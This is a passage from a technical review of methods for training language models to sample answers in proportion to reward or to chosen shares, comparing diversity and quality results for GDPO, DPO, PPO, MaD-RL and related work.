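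The loss is detailed balance, the part of the sub-trajectory loss that compares each prefix s with the prefix s′ that is one token longer. The flow through s, R(s)/π(stop|s), times π(s′|s) should equal the flow through s′. R(s) covers only the last token of s, whereas the score in the sub-trajectory loss covered all its tokens. Multiplying the balance equations together shows that a model with zero loss produces each answer in proportion to R of the complete answer, which does not include the likelihood of the earlier tokens.

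Suppose the reference model gave the previous token a probability of 0.1 and gives the next one 0.5. If we ignore the stopping bonus and assume equal stopping probabilities, the loss is zero only if the trained model gives the next token a probability of 0.5/0.1 = 5, which is impossible. If the code follows the published formula, the target has much of the same gibberish problem as one that leaves out the reference model. Training only on answers from the dataset probably keeps the model from getting close to that target.

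Kwon and colleagues trained OPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on dialogue and summaries of Reddit posts. For dialogue, they measured diversity as the average embedding distance between answers, multiplied by 100, at three sampling temperatures. IPO is a variant of DPO with a different regularizer, and CPO is a preference-tuning method that doesn't use a reference model.

| Method | Diversity at 0.6 | Diversity at 0.8 | Diversity at 1.0 | Tokens per answer at 1.0 |
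|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.4 | 47.2 | 54.6 | 75 |
| PPO | 38.1 | 45.9 | 51.2 | 80 |
| DPO | 25.8 | 31.4 | 35.3 | 176 |
| IPO | 29.9 | 31.4 | 32.1 | 248 |
| CPO | 41.7 | 48.8 | 55.9 | 278 |
| GDPO | 42.4 | 50.0 | 69.0 | 69 |

GDPO's lead in diversity is large only at a temperature of 1.0. At 0.8 and 0.6, it is within about a point of CPO. Between 0.8 and 1.0, GDPO's diversity rises by 19 points, against about 7 for CPO and the supervised model. This would fit a model that spreads some probability over many unlikely tokens, which lower temperatures suppress. At 1.0, GDPO is also 14 points more diverse than the supervised model it started from. Tilting towards reward can raise diversity slightly when the reference model favours a mediocre answer, but an increase this large probably includes some unwanted variety. PPO, with a KL penalty at β = 0.1, lost only about 3 points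 of diversity, and the heavy losses in this experiment came from DPO and IPO.

The team measured quality by having GPT-4 compare each generated answer with the dataset's reference answer. On dialogue at a temperature of 1.0, DPO won 51.8 percent of these comparisons and GDPO won 43.7 percent, with a standard error of 9 points for GDPO. The estimate is too noisy to show whether GDPO matches DPO's quality or falls below it. Raising DPO's sampling temperature to 1.5 increased its diversity only to 50.8 and cut its win rate to 20.6 percent, so a higher temperature was not a substitute for different training. GDPO performed poorly on summaries. Kwon and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than variety in summaries, and they propose trying online training and better reward designs next.

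### Newer work on open-ended diversity

Since 2025, work on reward-proportional training has concentrated on reasoning. Zhu and colleagues tested FlowRL on mathematics and code. *GFlowRL* (2026) scales a similar method to large reasoning models, both dense and sparse (sparse models use only part of the network for each token). Its main finding is that an estimate from the group of sampled answers can replace the learned network for Z, much as in VarGrad. Cho and colleagues list other uses of GFlowNets in language-model training, including red-teaming and writing prompts for image generators. Their list includes neither dialogue nor creative writing, but it is incomplete, since it omits GDPO. Bartoldson and colleagues used trajectory balance to train summarizers against a learned reward model, but measured only quality and closeness to the reference model.

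Developers who want varied open-ended text have mostly added a diversity bonus instead of sampling in proportion to reward. *Forty Shades of Blue*, a recent example, trains Qwen3-8B with prompts that assign the model one of six numbered roles ("You are role i") and scores the six answers to each request as a group. Each answer earns a quality reward from a reward model. Answers above a quality threshold also earn a bonus for their distance from the most similar of the other five. The threshold is slightly above the lowest score among five answers that the model gave to the same prompt before this training.

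This method raised average embedding diversity across its diversity benchmarks to 0.482, compared with 0.274 for the strongest version of DivPO, a DPO variant that trains on answers that are both distinctive and good. Its average accuracy on general tests, such as grade-school mathematics, was 7 points higher than DivPO's. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the model named 40 different shades, while the untrained model would have named about 18. Part of that variety comes from changing the role number in the prompt. When developers leave the role out, the model is supposed to behave normally.

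The diversity bonus rewards answers for being far apart, so a rare answer can become as common as a frequent one. Only the KL penalty keeps answers close to the reference model's proportions. The developer gets more coverage than p* would give but can't calculate in advance how often each kind of answer should appear, because the bonus doesn't define a distribution.

### Proportions that the developer chooses

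*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) sorts answers into named categories, such as the language of a solution, and trains towards a share the developer sets for each. Because the target doesn't come from a reward, there is no Z to estimate. Under the forward KL, an answer in category z gets a reward of P*(z)/P(z) − 1, where P* is the requested share and P is the share observed in a group of sampled answers. A separate term rewards correctness.

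Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics in five natural languages and on programming in five programming languages. Training on correctness alone pushed the model towards Chinese on one mathematics set, Spanish on the other, and Python for code. MaD-RL came much closer to equal shares but lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 8.5 points. The forward KL fitted best on a test task without a correctness reward, while the reverse KL usually fitted best when correctness was also rewarded. In some runs, a requested category still fell below 2 percent of answers, and the reward could not restore a category once it was missing from a whole group.

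In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) train a model to sample from distributions described in the prompt. When asked to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5 percent of the time, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gave heads a probability of 67.8 percent. Training reduced this to 4.1 percent, still about eight times the target. The model had usually named the right distribution beforehand, so knowing the distribution was not enough to sample from it correctly. The method needs a short list of possible outcomes, which stories and advice don't have.

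### Do the gains with verifiers carry over?

In the Lean experiments, divergences near the reverse KL gave higher accuracy and less variety, while those near the forward KL gave lower accuracy and more variety. Go and colleagues found the same trade-off with a sentiment classifier as the reward. The choice of divergence therefore seems to affect diversity with learned rewards too, at least in small models and with a classifier much simpler than a model of human preferences.

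The guarantee behind the filtered target does not hold for learned reward models, because they almost never score two good answers equally. At a low β, even a small scoring error concentrates the target on one of them, and no choice of divergence corrects this. β therefore matters more with a learned reward model than with a verifier.

Coverage is also less useful without a verifier to find the attempt that works. Using a reward model to pick the best of 256 answers favors answers that the model overrates. If a badly overrated answer turns up once in a thousand samples, it has a 23 percent chance of being in the batch and will then probably get the highest score. Variety still helps a writer who wants several drafts, or a service that shouldn't give millions of people the same advice, but people have to choose among the answers.

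A decisive comparison would test a KL-penalized baseline at several values of β and have human judges rate samples of matched diversity. Go and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 for their sentiment task, and Kwon and colleagues used only that value for PPO. In Kwon and colleagues' dialogue experiment, the PPO run kept most of the supervised model's diversity.
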